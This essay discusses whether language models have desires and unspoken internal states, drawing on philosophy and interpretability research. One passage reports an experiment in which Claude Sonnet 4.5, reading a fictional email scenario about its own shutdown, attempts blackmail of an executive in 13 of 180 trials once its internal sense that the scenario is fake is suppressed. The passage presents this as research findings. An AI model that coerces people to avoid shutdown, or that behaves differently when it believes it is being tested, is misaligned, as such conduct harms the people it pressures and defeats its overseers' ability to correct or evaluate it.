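Whether a model's words have meaning depends partly on whether it has intentions, which it could hardly have without beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether models have beliefs and desires into whether they have internal representations and whether they have stable enough dispositions to act. They argue that language models have internal representations according to each of the main philosophical theories of representation, but find the evidence on dispositions inconclusive.

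Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman consider desires more directly in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, from the standpoint of interpretationism. On this view, which is close to Dennett's, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. It is fairly easy to argue that a model that works on long tasks has desires. When a user asks it to repair a program, it may make a change, run a test, see it fail and try something else. It keeps taking steps that it represents as likely to get the program working, which is roughly what Michael Smith's definition of desire requires.

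The main difficulty is that a model's apparent desires change easily. The same model will write as a pirate who wants treasure or a monk who wants none, depending on the user's request. Its helpfulness might be another role, one its developers trained it to play by default. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing* that people talk for reasons. For example, they ask questions because they want to know something and think the listener may be able to tell them. A model may ask about someone's holiday only because such questions are common at that point in a conversation.

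A model could change roles and still have some stable desires, just as an actor who plays a pirate one day and a monk the next still wants to play both parts well. A reasonable test would be to put a model in many roles and see whether it makes the same sacrifices for the same outcome in all of them.

The answer also depends on what desires are. Strawson's account requires pleasure and displeasure, and there is no agreed way to detect these in a language model. Schroeder's account requires learning from reward, which models typically do during training but not while they talk to users. It would be premature either to treat a model's statements about its wants as reports or to conclude that it has no wants.

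### What a model represents but does not say

If some internal states guide a language model, it may be unable to put all of them into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied which states the company's Claude models can talk about. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model processes each token in a series of stages called layers. The researchers measured how a slight change to its state at one layer would, on average, affect its state at the final layer, from which it computes the next token. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated

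*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*),

where *h*(*ℓ*) is the state at layer *ℓ*, *h*(final) is the state at the last layer, for the same token or a later one, and the average covers 1,000 passages of text. Using this result, they could assign each token a direction in the model's internal state that would tend to make the model produce that token sooner or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens. Applied to a particular state, it gives a list of words that the state makes the model more inclined to say.

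The words the lens shows need not appear in the model's output. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", and the model answered 8. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Replacing an unspoken step in this way produced the expected answer in 70 per cent of trials on 50 similar prompts.

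These verbalizable states make up only a small part of what the model represents. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part made up of lens directions, which typically accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the remainder. In one test, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the lens part with the corresponding part for a different answer, that answer appeared among the model's top five candidates in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the remainder instead had this effect in only 5 per cent.

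Another experiment shows that the remainder can guide where a model breaks lines. The model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length, and started new lines in roughly the right places. It must have kept track of the length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. They then replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The model then answered 65 but kept breaking lines in the same places.

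Before anyone asked about it, the line length guided the model but was not in a form the model could report. Similarly, a practised typist's fingers can find a key that she could not immediately locate on a diagram. But the model could state the number when asked, so the information was unspoken rather than inexpressible. Nor was the line length a motivation, because if the model wanted anything here, it was to continue the passage properly, and the line length only helped it do so. Most of the other content that the researchers identified outside the verbalizable part concerned grammar and similar routine details.

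An experiment using a fictional story about blackmail is more relevant to motivation. In the story, an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake" and related words, its output described the situation as a test in 3 per cent of trials, down from 71 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

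The state behind "fake" evidently influenced what the model did, but it worked more like a belief than a desire, since it was about what kind of situation the model was in. "Survival" might be a sign that the model wanted to keep running, or equally that it had understood the story, because a person reading a thriller would have the same word in mind without fearing a shutdown. Removing "survival" and seeing whether attempts at blackmail became rarer would help decide between these explanations. Either way, both are ordinary English words that the model can say.

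The method could easily miss a motivation that has no name, because it assigns directions only to single tokens. Even "prompt injection", the term for hidden instructions that trick a model, appears as two separate words. The researchers could not interpret some of the words the lens produced, and suggest that these might be noise, concepts with no one-word name, or meaningful content that they failed to recognise. Some of these words might reflect a want that the model cannot express, but at present nobody can distinguish such a want from noise. The findings have also had little outside confirmation so far, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download.

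Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words may have a special place in these models because the models can only produce tokens. They predict that models that also generate images might develop a visual equivalent. If this is right, language models are a poor guide to animals. A dog acts by running, digging and sniffing, so we have no reason to expect the states that guide it to correspond to words.

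### New words for a model's concepts

If a model represents something that has no name, people could try giving it one. Schut and colleagues noted that a truly new chess concept might need a new term. One of them, Been Kim, later developed this idea with Hewitt and Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which argues that people should invent words for concepts they want to teach to machines and for machine concepts they want to learn. A useful word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

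In one demonstration, researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vector that represents it. Users could then control the length of the model's answers by including the word in a request.

A follow-up paper from later in 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, examines whether a model can explain such words. The researchers trained new words on examples of concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what each word meant. It described the word for incorrect answers as relating to a lack of complete or coherent answers. To check these descriptions, the researchers used them in requests in place of the new words and measured whether the model's answers still showed the concept. This is much better evidence than the description alone because it compares the description with the model's behavior, just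 as Kanzi's companions compared his request for a banana with his choice when they offered him several fruits.

Some of the descriptions included words that people see as unrelated to the concept but that affected the model in much the same way as the new word did. The researchers call these machine-only synonyms. A person could use one to get the right kind of answer without understanding why it works, which is a practical form of piggybacking. The person would understand the result, but the connection between the word and the answer seems alien and may be only an accident of training.

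The researchers also started from concepts people already had when they taught the model new words for flattery and incorrect answers. The grandmasters had to learn unfamiliar concepts from a machine. That task is more relevant to inexpressible wants, but it is also harder because researchers have no familiar examples to start from.

A word that makes a model write briefly works as an instruction, and the model's compliance is not evidence that it wanted to be brief before. To find an unexpressed want, researchers would first have to identify a state that already led the model to pursue some outcome, and then name that state. If the model used the name to ask for the outcome, and stopped pursuing the outcome once it was achieved, they would have reason to think that the model had previously lacked only the word.
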